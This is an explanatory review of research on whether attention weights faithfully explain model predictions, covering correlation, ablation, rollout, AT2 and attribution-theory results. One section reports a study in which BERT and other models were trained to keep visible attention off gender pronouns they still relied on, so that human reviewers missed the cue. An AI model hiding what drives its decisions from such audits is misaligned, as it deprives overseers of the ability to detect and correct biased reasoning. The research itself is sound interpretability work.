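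τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. A score of 0.37 means the rankings put about 68 percent of pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Jain and Wallace also tested a simpler network that processes each word separately and then takes a weighted average. The table gives the average tau for some of their tasks. Each classification row shows one of the two classes, and the average for the other class differed by less than 0.1.

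| Task | Recurrent network, gradients | Recurrent network, leave-one-out | Averaging network, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Is a post about baseball or hockey? | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Does a hospital record indicate diabetes? | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Is a patient's anemia acute or chronic? | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

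The averaging network's better scores suggest that the trouble comes from the recurrent network's hidden states, each of which also contains information from the surrounding words. A heat map that colours the words for the recurrent network therefore shows weights on mixtures of words, whereas each weight in the averaging network applies to one word.

One objection is that long texts contain many irrelevant words that are ranked arbitrarily, and this lowers tau. Jain and Wallace accept this possibility but note that it should affect the other comparisons equally. Yet gradients and leave-one-out effects generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with the recurrent network's attention. The attention weights might still identify the same few top words as the other measures, which tau over a whole text would not show.

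The result shows that attention weights can't substitute for gradients or deletion tests in these networks. It doesn't prove that the weights are wrong, since either of two conflicting rankings could be. Jain and Wallace say that gradients are not the ground truth.

### The same output from different weights

Jain and Wallace also tested whether replacing a trained network's attention weights changed its output. For one negative film review, the network put much of its attention on the word "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. They found other weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the output was still 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006.

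This is possible because a classifier with two possible answers reduces everything to one number. The final layer in effect gives each hidden state a score, and the output depends only on the weighted average of the scores. Here is an invented example with three words:

| Word | Score of its hidden state | Original weight | Alternative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| waste | −5.0 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| movie | −4.0 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
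| was | −4.6 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Both sets of weights give an average of −4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.01. The hidden state for "was" has a strongly negative score because the network has already mixed in information from nearby words such as "waste".

Jain and Wallace searched systematically for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They often found sets whose difference from the originals was close to the maximum possible. The main exception was hospital records that the network classified as showing diabetes. These records tend to contain a few telltale words, and moving attention away from those words changed the prediction considerably.

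These experiments refute the idea that the output depends on one particular pattern of attention. If emphasising "was" would have led to the same answer, the answer can't be evidence that the network needed to emphasise "waste". However, the researchers inserted the alternative weights by hand, so the experiments don't show that any trained network would produce them.

### Setting weights to zero

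Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only the weaker claim that a large weight identifies an important hidden state, whatever mixture of words that state contains. They set one weight to zero, scaled up the others to sum to one again, and reran the final layer.

The networks sorted questions by topic and predicted the ratings in reviews. In the versions that applied attention to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the decision in roughly 10 to 14 percent of documents. Removing a randomly chosen sentence instead changed it much less often, so the highest weight is somewhat informative. But in 84 to 90 percent of documents, neither removal changed the decision, even though most documents had ten sentences or fewer.

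A sentence can be relevant even if removing it doesn't change the decision. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough for the decision. Similarly, a detector might find a person from the head or the legs, so covering only one would make no difference.

Serrano and Smith therefore also removed weights one after another, from the largest down, until the decision changed. If attention ranked the hidden states well, this should have taken few removals, but it often took a great many. Removing states in the order of their gradients usually took fewer. For every network that mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did. In networks without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

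Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy indicator of importance and "by no means a fail-safe" one. Their test refutes the claim that the items with the largest weights form a short list of reasons for the decision, but not the weaker claim that an item with a very large weight is more likely to matter than one chosen at random.

### "Attention is not not Explanation"

In the best-known reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results "convincing" but made two objections to the experiment with alternative weights.

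A network computes its attention weights from its hidden states, using parts that it learned with the rest of the network, so replacing the weights by hand breaks that connection. Jain and Wallace also searched for replacement weights separately for each text. An average film review in their data has 179 words, so they could adjust 179 weights to match a single output.

The other objection is that attention may provide one explanation, even if it is not the only one. This is reasonable if the purpose is to give a user one sensible reason, but it is less helpful for a safety review. If the detector can recognise a pedestrian from either the person's outline or the crossing, a map that highlights only the outline does not show that the detector may also falsely detect pedestrians on empty crossings.

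Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran experiments of their own. They measured performance by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of cases the network correctly finds, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses.

The researchers first gave every word the same weight. On two news tasks this barely lowered F1, from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. They dropped both tasks because a network that does nearly as well without learned attention is a poor test of whether attention explains anything. On the diabetes records, equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706.

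They also retrained the same network eight times from different random starting points. For records without a diabetes diagnosis, the weights varied a great deal between these ordinary networks, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for such records are less surprising.

Wiegreffe and Pinter had objected to weights inserted by hand, so they trained whole networks to imitate the original network's outputs while producing different attention weights. They partly succeeded. On film reviews, one such network had an F1 of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, although its weights differed from the original's by 0.405, where the maximum possible difference is about 0.69. The differences in weights were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found for the same change in output. Wiegreffe and Pinter still concluded that the result should make people cautious about treating attention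 as the one faithful explanation.

### Can the weights guide a simpler model?

Their most original test used the attention weights to guide a simple model that looks at each word separately and has no information about its neighbours. If the weights identify useful words, they should help this model too. The F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Sentences from film reviews | Full film reviews |
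|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the original network's weights than with weights it learned itself. The adversarial network's weights were much less useful on three of the four tasks.

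The diabetes comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the original weights. At the setting used for this test, the adversarial network's F1 on diabetes had dropped to 0.690, so it no longer imitated the original well. The result for full film reviews is stronger evidence, because there the adversarial network performed as well as the original and its weights were still poor guides.

On the anemia task, the adversarial weights worked as well as the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that most of these records are positive and contain a few telltale words, which makes it hard for an adversarial network to shift its attention weights to other words. The adversarial weights were only slightly closer to the originals than on the other tasks (a difference of about 0.58, compared with more than 0.61).

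The test refutes the claim that attention weights are arbitrary. But it measures whether the weights highlight words that are useful for the task, not whether the recurrent network relied on them. A doctor who knew nothing about the network would probably also help the simple model by highlighting "insulin" in the diabetes records.

The experiment with imitating networks is weak evidence against attention for a similar reason. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that it depends on the assumption that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. But D'Amour and colleagues found that models that score equally well can rely on different features. The attention maps of such models would differ, and both might be faithful. Showing that attention is misleading requires a network that relies on something its attention weights leave out.

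### Low attention to a feature the model uses

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models to give very little attention to certain words while still performing well on tasks where those words were known to help. The models included BERT, so this part of the evidence covers a transformer, although the researchers restricted how information could flow through it.

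In the clearest case, BERT had to classify short biographies as being about a man or a woman. The researchers had labelled the biographies by their pronouns. With the pronouns removed, BERT was right 72.8 percent of the time. The researchers then left the pronouns in and trained BERT to keep its visible attention off them. The pronouns received less than 0.001 percent of that attention, but BERT was still right 99.9 percent of the time. It could hardly have reached that score without using the pronouns.

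In some of the recurrent models, information from the pronouns had already passed into neighbouring hidden states before the attention layer. One of these models therefore still classified more than 99 percent of the biographies correctly when Pruthi and colleagues set its attention weights on the pronouns to exactly zero.

The researchers then asked three graduate students to look at attention maps from models that distinguish surgeons from other physicians. The training data made gender a useful cue, and all the models used it. Each student judged 50 predictions from each model. They thought gender had influenced 66 percent of the predictions when they saw the ordinary attention maps, but 0 percent when they saw the altered ones. They rated the altered maps almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 versus 3.00 out of 4).

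Only three students looked at the maps, but the result doesn't depend much on their number, because the altered maps showed almost no attention to gender and so gave readers nothing to notice. The study shows that a model can rely on an input that gets little attention, so a dark crossing on an attention map is not evidence that the detector ignores crossings.

Pruthi and colleagues do not show that ordinary training hides cues in this way, and they describe the value of ordinary attention weights as an open question. However, a supplier could deliberately hide a cue, and ordinary training does not specifically reward weights that make good explanations.

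### Does a transformer's output determine its weights?

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) examines mathematically whether different attention weights could have produced the same output from a head. If only one set could have, the weights are identifiable.

In BERT, each head's value vectors contain 64 numbers, so the head's output at each position gives 64 equations for the attention weights. The weights must also add up to one, which gives another equation. If the pedestrian detector's heads are the same size, each position in an image of 1,410 patches has 1,410 unknown weights and only 65 equations. Brunner and colleagues proved that in such cases infinitely many sets of weights generally produce the same output, even if every weight has to be positive.

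Three tokens are enough to show this if each value is a single number. Let the values be 1, 0 and −1:

| | Weights on the three tokens | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Alternative | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Effective attention for both | 0.1, 0, −0.1 | 0.2 |

The last row shows effective attention, the remedy Brunner and colleagues proposed, which subtracts the part of the weights that has no influence on the head's output. It is the same for both sets of weights, but its values can be negative and need not add up to one, so they cannot be read as shares.

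In BERT, effective attention and ordinary attention were identical for texts of up to 64 tokens and diverged as texts grew longer. In effective attention, the large weights on the separator token in the middle layers mostly disappeared, which fits the finding that this token's value vectors have small norms.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) replied in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that a head can't produce just any set of weights. It calculates them from queries and keys, which also contain only 64 numbers each, and this limits the patterns it can create across all positions. This is close to a mathematical version of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection.

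Bhardwaj and colleagues took film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and constructed 1,000 alternative sets of attention weights for each. All of these met Brunner and colleagues' conditions for valid alternatives, but the attention head could not have produced any of them. The weights are therefore more identifiable than the original proof suggests. Since the alternatives were random, the experiment can't rule out others that the head could produce, and Bhardwaj and colleagues accept that the weights may still not be unique.

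Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, tried to keep the uniqueness of effective attention while producing weights that can be read as shares. Their "efficient attention" also removes the part of the weights that has no effect, but keeps the total at one. In the example above, both sets of weights become about 0.43, 0.33 and 0.23.

They also claim to prove that efficient attention is never negative, but a small change to the example contradicts this. With the same three values and weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, their method gives about 0.76, 0.33 and −0.09. These weights still add up to one and give the right output, but a token can't have a share of −9 percent. Efficient attention therefore makes the weights unique again, but they can't always be read as percentages.

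Naim and Asher tested their method on the kind of network used in the 2019 experiments, not on a transformer. As expected from the mathematics, replacing ordinary weights with efficient ones changed the predictions very little, typically by 0.02 to 0.03.

Uniqueness would answer only part of the criticism. It would mean that a head's output determines how much the head drew from each position, but it would not show which patches the information at those positions came from or whether later layers used it.

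### The case for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, question why anyone would use attention weights to find which parts of the input mattered most to a prediction, which was the goal of most researchers in the dispute. Saliency methods are designed for that goal and usually follow the calculation from input to output, whereas attention weights describe a single point along the way. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients, since those researchers could use the gradients instead.

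The simplest of several kinds of saliency method uses the gradient, which measures how sensitive a model's output is to each input. But the output can be sensitive to something that is absent. If a detector's score includes 3 × u, where u is the amount of umbrella in view, the gradient for u is 3 even when there is no umbrella. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 3 × 0 = 0, which better describes the umbrella's contribution to the score for that image.

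Gradients can also be misleadingly small. When a detector's score is already near its maximum, a little more evidence hardly changes it, even if that evidence is what raised the score. The integrated gradients method addresses this by averaging the gradients over small steps from a blank input to the real one.

Leave-one-out tests, another kind of saliency method, take 1,411 runs of the model for an image of 1,410 patches: one with each patch removed and one on the intact image. A basic gradient takes only one forward and one backward pass, so needing little computation is a weak argument for attention.

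Saliency methods have faults too. An image with a patch missing may look unlike anything in the training data, so the detector could fail because of the hole rather than the loss of what the patch contained. Some saliency methods have also proved unreliable. Bastings and Filippova add that a single score for each part of the input can't fully explain a complicated model. Their argument shows that engineers have no particular reason to use attention by default, but they still have to test whichever method they choose.

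### A matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail a test of perfect faithfulness, because an explanation simplifies the model, so it must be wrong for some inputs. They would prefer to determine for which models, tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough to be useful.

The evidence on attention fits this view. Even in Jain and Wallace's experiments, the weights behaved sensibly in the averaging network and on records that showed diabetes. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) describes recurrent networks trained to keep their hidden states different from one another. Shuffling the attention weights in these networks changed the output significantly, as expected if the weights mattered.

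The answer also depends on the task. Bastings and Filippova cite work in which making attention weights equal badly damaged a translation model, while random weights barely affected text classifiers. Results from text classification may therefore not apply to models that depend heavily on attention. However, Dangal and Shakya increased the attention that several language transformers gave to words such as "the" and "of" by 16 to 24 percent and found no consistent benefit.

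Some researchers now test whether the inputs with the highest attention weights drove a model's prediction. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) cites Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence of attention, then removes the highest-weighted sentences from each legal case and checks whether the model's predictions change. For the pedestrian detector, engineers could cover the patches with the most attention and, for comparison, the same number of patches chosen at random. The comparison is needed because the detector might miss a pedestrian when any patches are covered, regardless of their attention weights.

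## Can attention be turned into a reliable attribution method?

An attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to an output. Raw attention weights make poor attributions, but they contain some information about what a model used, and researchers have tried several ways to extract it. They usually judge the result by ablation, which means removing or masking part of the input and running the model again.

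### Two scores based on ablation

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses two scores of this kind. The top-k drop is the fall in the logarithm of the output's probability when the k parts with the highest attributions are removed. Suppose the pedestrian detector gives a probability of 0.90 that an image contains a person. Removing the two patches that method A ranks highest lowers the probability to 0.30, a drop of ln(0.90/0.30), or 1.10. Removing method B's top two patches lowers it only to 0.60, a drop of 0.41, so method A did better at finding patches the detector needed.

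The linear datamodeling score tests all the attributions instead of only the highest ones. Researchers remove random groups of parts, add up the attributions of the parts that remain, and check whether higher totals go with higher probabilities. Suppose a method gives 0.5 to a person's upper body, 0.3 to the legs and 0.1 to the stripes of a crossing:

| Parts left in the image | Sum of attributions | Actual probability |
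|---|---|---|
| Upper body and legs | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Upper body and stripes | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Legs and stripes | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Stripes | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The score is Spearman's rank correlation between the last two columns:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of ablations and d is the difference between an ablation's two ranks. The middle two rows are in the wrong order, so Σd² is 2 and the score is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. A perfect order would score 1 and a random one about 0.

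### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the mixture of information at each position back to the input patches. They average the attention weights of all the heads in a layer into one matrix, W, and allow for the information that stays in place by mixing W equally with the identity matrix, I:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

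They then multiply the matrices for all the layers together, from the last to the first.

An example with two positions and two layers shows the effect. Suppose the image has only two patches, one showing a kerb and the other a face, and the detector's output depends on the final vector at the kerb's position. In layer 1, the kerb's position gives a weight of 0.2 to itself and 0.8 to the face, while the face's position attends only to itself. In layer 2, the kerb's position gives 0.8 to itself and 0.2 to the face. After the mixing step, the kerb's weights on itself and the face are 0.6 and 0.4 in layer 1, and 0.9 and 0.1 in layer 2.

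*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains that the matrix product multiplies the weights along each path and adds the results. Information from the face can move to the kerb's position in layer 1 and stay there, which contributes 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. It can also stay at the face's position in layer 1 and move in layer 2, which contributes 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. Rollout therefore gives the face 46 percent, while the last layer's attention weights alone give it 20 percent.

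Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer transformer they had trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and ranked the words by how much the replacement changed the probability of the right answer. The table shows the average correlation between that ranking and three others, over 2,000 sentences. Attention flow is a variant of rollout in which a path can carry only as much as its weakest link allows.

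| Method | First layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 |

Rollout did much better than raw attention from the last layer, but raw attention from the first layer did almost as well as rollout. The results also varied a lot between sentences. All the methods did badly on DistilBERT, a pretrained language model that Abnar and Zuidema used to classify film reviews. The correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention in the last layer and 0.13 for rollout.

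The equal mix of W and I is a convenient assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. Kobayashi and colleagues found that about four-fifths of the information at a position in BERT was already there before the attention layer. If the mix in the example were 0.2W + 0.8I, the face's share would fall from 46 to 19 percent.

Rollout also leaves out the value vectors and the small networks between attention steps, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a description of how attention passes information along, which may differ from how the model's vectors change. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout favours the first tokens in models that process text from left to right. These tokens already receive a large share of the weight as attention sinks.

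Another limitation of rollout is that it estimates each patch's contribution regardless of which class scores highest, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out. A rollout map for the detector therefore could not distinguish patches that counted as evidence for a pedestrian from patches that counted against one.

### Following the output backward

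One way to tie attention to a particular answer is to multiply each weight by the gradient of that answer's score with respect to the weight. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) do this in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, ignoring negative gradients and averaging over all heads. They then divide the credit among tokens using Shapley values. A token's Shapley value is the amount it adds to a group of other tokens, averaged over all the groups it could join.

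Eggen and colleagues note that attention weights themselves provably can't be Shapley values, so they calculate Shapley values for a simplified game based on the weights. In the simplest of their three versions, the value of a group is the sum of its tokens' scores, so each token's Shapley value equals its original score and the calculation adds nothing. In all three versions, the result is only as faithful as the simplified game.

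Layer-wise relevance propagation follows more of the model's calculation. It starts with the score for one answer, such as "pedestrian", and works backward, dividing the score at each layer in proportion to what each neuron contributed. If a neuron with a relevance of 2 received 3 from an umbrella and 1 from a coat, the umbrella gets 1.5 and the coat 0.5. The total stays the same from layer to layer, which *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls conservation.

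The division becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If the umbrella had contributed 3 and the coat −2.9, their sum would be 0.1, and they would receive relevances of 60 and −58. A common remedy is to add a small constant, ε, to the sum before dividing. This limits such extremes, but the relevances no longer add up exactly to the original total.

Early versions for transformers applied these rules only inside the attention step and skipped the small networks that follow it. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extended the method to the whole transformer, with rules designed for attention layers. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) shows how to calculate relevance efficiently as

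R = x × g

where x is an input value and g is its gradient, calculated with modified rules at the attention, normalization and other nonlinear steps. *AttnLRP* therefore costs about as much as one backward pass. It can also attribute an output to vectors inside the model, which helps engineers find the layer where a false cue enters the decision.

Achtibat and colleagues tested the method on three language models and on vision transformers, and found it more faithful than the alternatives they tried. A later paper, *Revisiting LRP*, objects that such methods ignore positional encoding, the part of a transformer that represents where each token is. The methods therefore lose some of the relevance, and their maps can't show that the detector relied on where something was in the image.

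### AT2 and the usefulness of individual heads

Rollout averages the heads in each layer, although some heads are much more informative than others. Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a language model that had to find the shortest field goal in a report on an American football game. One head concentrated on the three distances that the answer mentioned, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words.

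Their method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), learns one coefficient for each head. To score a source, such as a sentence in the report, it measures how much attention each head gave that sentence while the model was writing its answer. It multiplies each head's figure by that head's coefficient and adds up the results:

score of source s = Σ θₕ × aₕ(s)

Here aₕ(s) is the attention from head h to source s, averaged over the words of the answer, and θₕ is the head's coefficient. An invented example shows why the coefficients matter. In it, head 1 of the pedestrian detector has a coefficient of 1 and head 2 has a coefficient of 0.1.

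| Patch | Head 1 | Head 2 | Average attention | AT2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road surface | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Person | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Crossing | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

The average ranks the road surface first because head 2 puts most of its weight there. AT2 ranks it last.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and ran 32 ablations of each. In every ablation, they hid each source with probability one half and recorded how likely the model was to produce its original answer. They then adjusted the coefficients until the scores of the visible sources correlated as closely as possible with those likelihoods. This took about 64,000 runs of the model, but only had to be done once per model.

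AT2 was compared with three alternatives: average attention, gradients, and a separate set of 32 to 256 ablations for each new example. The tests used two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and covered news summaries and questions about documents, with 400 examples from each dataset. For a third model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, the task was to find which parts of the reasoning had influenced the answer.

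AT2 consistently beat average attention and gradients on both scores. It performed about as well as running many new ablations for each example, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions did about as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients learned for single tokens also worked for whole sentences.

Scoring a new example with AT2 takes less than half as long as running the model once, whereas direct ablation needs at least 32 runs for similar quality. AT2 also requires 64,000 initial runs, so it uses less total computation than direct ablation only after about 2,000 examples.

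Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried using AT2 to filter passages in the HotpotQA dataset, where each question comes with several passages, of which only two are relevant. Deleting the passages with the lowest AT2 scores improved the model's answers more than deleting those chosen by average attention or by 32 ablations. This is useful evidence because the dataset supplies the right answers, so the test doesn't depend only on how the model responds to ablation.

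AT2 works because it uses ablations to calibrate how informative each head's attention weights are about the output. Without this calibration, the same weights were very inaccurate for Phi-3.5-mini, so AT2's success doesn't justify reading an ordinary attention map as an explanation.

The calibration is also specific to one trained model, so engineers who retrain the detector would have to repeat it. Each head has a single coefficient for all inputs, which suits a head that behaves consistently better than the head in Gemma 7B that adds a long vector after an apostrophe and almost nothing otherwise. AT2 also measures only direct attention from the answer to each source. If a sentence influences the answer through another token, AT2 may attribute the influence to that token.

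### What happens when researchers increase attention?

AT2 predicts what happens when a source is removed. Dangal and Shakya instead kept every word and added up to 2 to the attention scores of function words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and commas, before the softmax step in every head and layer. This produced the 16 to 24 percent rise in attention mentioned earlier, which is modest in absolute terms. In OPT-1.3B, the average weight rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131.

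| Model | Runs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | About 1.6 percentage points better at distances of 10 to 30 tokens, 0.3 points worse at 40 to 90 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Up to 5 points worse |

All four models are small, and two runs are too few to establish that the change harms LLaMA-3.2-3B. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so the intervention may have been weaker at the longer distances where they found no benefit.

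Adding commas at likely clause boundaries did less damage than adding random words. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the probability of the target word fell by 0.007 with commas and by 0.029 with random words. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words matter more because of what the model computes at their positions than because of how much attention they receive. However, the random words also went into random places, so placement may explain some of the difference.

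They also claim that a faster decline of attention with distance doesn't predict worse recall, but in their main comparison, the model with the faster decline did worse. At a distance of 80 tokens, attention had fallen by 90 percent in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 82 percent in OPT-1.3B. LLaMA ranked the right name above three distractors in 58.5 percent of trials, compared with 84 percent for OPT.

The intervention is evidence against treating total attention as a measure of importance. It doesn't contradict AT2, because it raised attention in every head, including heads that AT2 might give a coefficient near zero.

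### Similar attention, different reasons

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked whether researchers can learn about a closed model, which they can use only through a company's interface, by studying an open one. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on yes-or-no questions about short passages, removing one sentence of the prompt at a time. The table shows their results for pairs of open models as r², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other explains.

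| Comparison | Median r² |
|---|---|
| How strongly the two models favour "yes" | 0.650 |
| Effect of removing the same sentence | 0.399 |
| Average attention to each sentence | 0.904 |
| Average attention in one model and removal effects in the other | 0.005 |

The models attended to mostly the same sentences but depended on them differently. Similar attention maps are therefore poor evidence that two models, such as a detector before and after retraining, reach their answers in the same way.

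The very poor result for attention in the last row is hard to interpret because Chlenski and colleagues correlated attention, which is always positive, with a change that can go in either direction. Suppose a model gives equal attention to two important sentences, and removing one makes "yes" less likely while removing the other makes it more likely. The attention weights correctly mark both sentences as important but can't predict the direction of the change, so over many such pairs the correlation would be close to zero. The result shows that average attention doesn't indicate which answer a sentence supports. It is weaker evidence about whether attention is higher for the sentences that matter.

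The choice of attention map also made a large difference. Rollout was almost uncorrelated with both the average and the maximum of the weights (r² of at most 0.054), so two engineers could both report "attention" for the same model and show nearly unrelated maps.

Ablations carried over between models somewhat better. When one sentence strongly supported the answer, removing sentences from Qwen 2.5-14B's prompt identified the most influential sentence for GPT-4o 82 percent of the time. Choosing the sentence with the most words in common was right 63 percent of the time, and chance would give 29 percent. For the remaining prompts, Qwen's success rate fell to 47 percent. Chlenski and colleagues could not raise the rate by selecting the prompts on which Qwen was most confident.

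### Newer methods compared with rollout

Attribution is harder when a model writes out its reasoning, because a sentence in the prompt may affect the answer only through an intermediate step. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) applies the idea behind rollout to the text the model has written instead of to its layers. Suppose an answer draws 40 percent on sentence 1 of the prompt and 60 percent on an intermediate step, which itself draws entirely on sentence 2. Counting only direct influence would give sentence 1 all the credit that goes to the prompt, while tracing influence through the intermediate step gives 60 percent to sentence 2 and 40 percent to sentence 1.

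This method raised the faithfulness scores of existing attribution methods by up to 40 percent on average. Like rollout, it assumes that influence is never negative and adds up, so it can't show when a sentence counted against the answer. Walker and Ewetz say that propagating negative values would make the results unstable.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, report a much larger advantage over rollout. HETA takes a version of rollout weighted by the size of the value vectors and multiplies it by the sum of two other measures. One is curvature, which can detect an effect where the gradient is zero, and the other is how much masking the token changes the model's prediction. On one test with the language model GPT-J, HETA scored 10.3, the next-best method in the main comparison scored 2.05, and rollout scored 0.41.

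These results warrant caution. The comparison with rollout is uneven because the test measures how the output responds to disturbing the input, and HETA's own score already includes the effect of masking each token. HETA also scored 4.80 on a second measure, defined as the share of attribution on relevant text minus the share on irrelevant text. That difference can't exceed 1, so either the reported numbers are wrong or a different formula produced them.

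### What does it mean to remove something?

All these comparisons treat ablation as the right answer, but covering a pedestrian's legs with a grey rectangle also adds a rectangle to the image. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list different meanings of "absent", which can produce different attributions for the same model. Engineers might replace the legs with:

- a fixed reference, such as plain grey
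- the same area of other images, which might show sky or a parked van
- whatever usually appears there, given the rest of the image

If the upper body is still visible, the last option would usually put the legs back in, so the detector's output would hardly change and the legs would appear unimportant. Replacing the legs with a piece of sky might make them look essential. The second and third options agree in general only if the parts of an image are independent, which they aren't.

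Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoid strange replacements by making every head ignore the hidden tokens, though a text with half its sentences missing is still unusual. Researchers who remove a whole attention head can replace its output with its average over a dataset instead of with zero. Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe this as a partial remedy in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*.

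Another reply is that ablation is correct by definition, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues define influence as the effect of removal. That definition makes the score meaningful, but a safety engineer usually wants to know about scenes that could occur. Changing the scene in a simulator avoids the rectangle problem. For recorded images, trying several replacements at least shows whether the conclusion depends on which one is used.

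### Parts that can replace each other

Kadem and Zheng also warn about redundancy, the problem that complicated Serrano and Smith's single removals. Suppose the detector gives a probability of 0.95 if it can see a person's upper body, legs or both, and 0.05 otherwise. Removing one part at a time would give each part an importance of zero.

Random ablations handle this better. If each part is visible half the time, hiding the legs lowers the probability by 0.90 when the upper body is also hidden and by nothing when it isn't. The average is 0.45, and the upper body gets the same score. The two scores add up to 0.90, the correct effect of removing both parts. But they also predict that removing one part would lower the probability by 0.45, when it would change nothing, and no pair of fixed scores can get both cases right.

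Engineers can test pairs of patches directly, but an image of 1,410 patches has 993,345 pairs. They can more practically group the patches into a few meaningful parts and test every combination. Five parts, for example, have only 32 combinations. The result then depends on whether the engineers chose the right parts.

### What do the impossibility theorems rule out?

Better ablations would not remove every limit. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods with two properties that many researchers consider desirable. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for an input and its average output for a baseline, such as a black image. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's effect. Integrated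 gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

Suppose two detectors respond only to the width of an umbrella. Both give a score of 0.2 for no umbrella and 0.6 for the umbrella in the current image, which is half a metre wide. Completeness requires the attribution to be 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 for both. But detector A's score rises steadily with width, while detector B's peaks at 0.8 for a smaller umbrella and is already falling at half a metre. A slightly wider umbrella would raise A's score and lower B's, but an engineer couldn't tell this from the attributions, which are identical.

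Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with many features too, provided the family of possible models is rich enough, as neural networks usually are, and the baseline includes inputs outside the range of changes in question. They treat the engineer's problem as a test with two possible errors. Sensitivity is the chance of recognising a detector like B, and specificity is the chance of recognising one like A. Using only a complete and linear attribution, the engineer can guarantee no more than

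sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

which a coin toss also achieves.

This proof covers the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on models produced by real training. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on eight datasets and tested whether attributions could identify which features the output was sensitive to, and in which direction. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. Simpler methods, including plain gradients, sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. The image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, so they are weaker evidence about larger parts of an image, such as a crossing.

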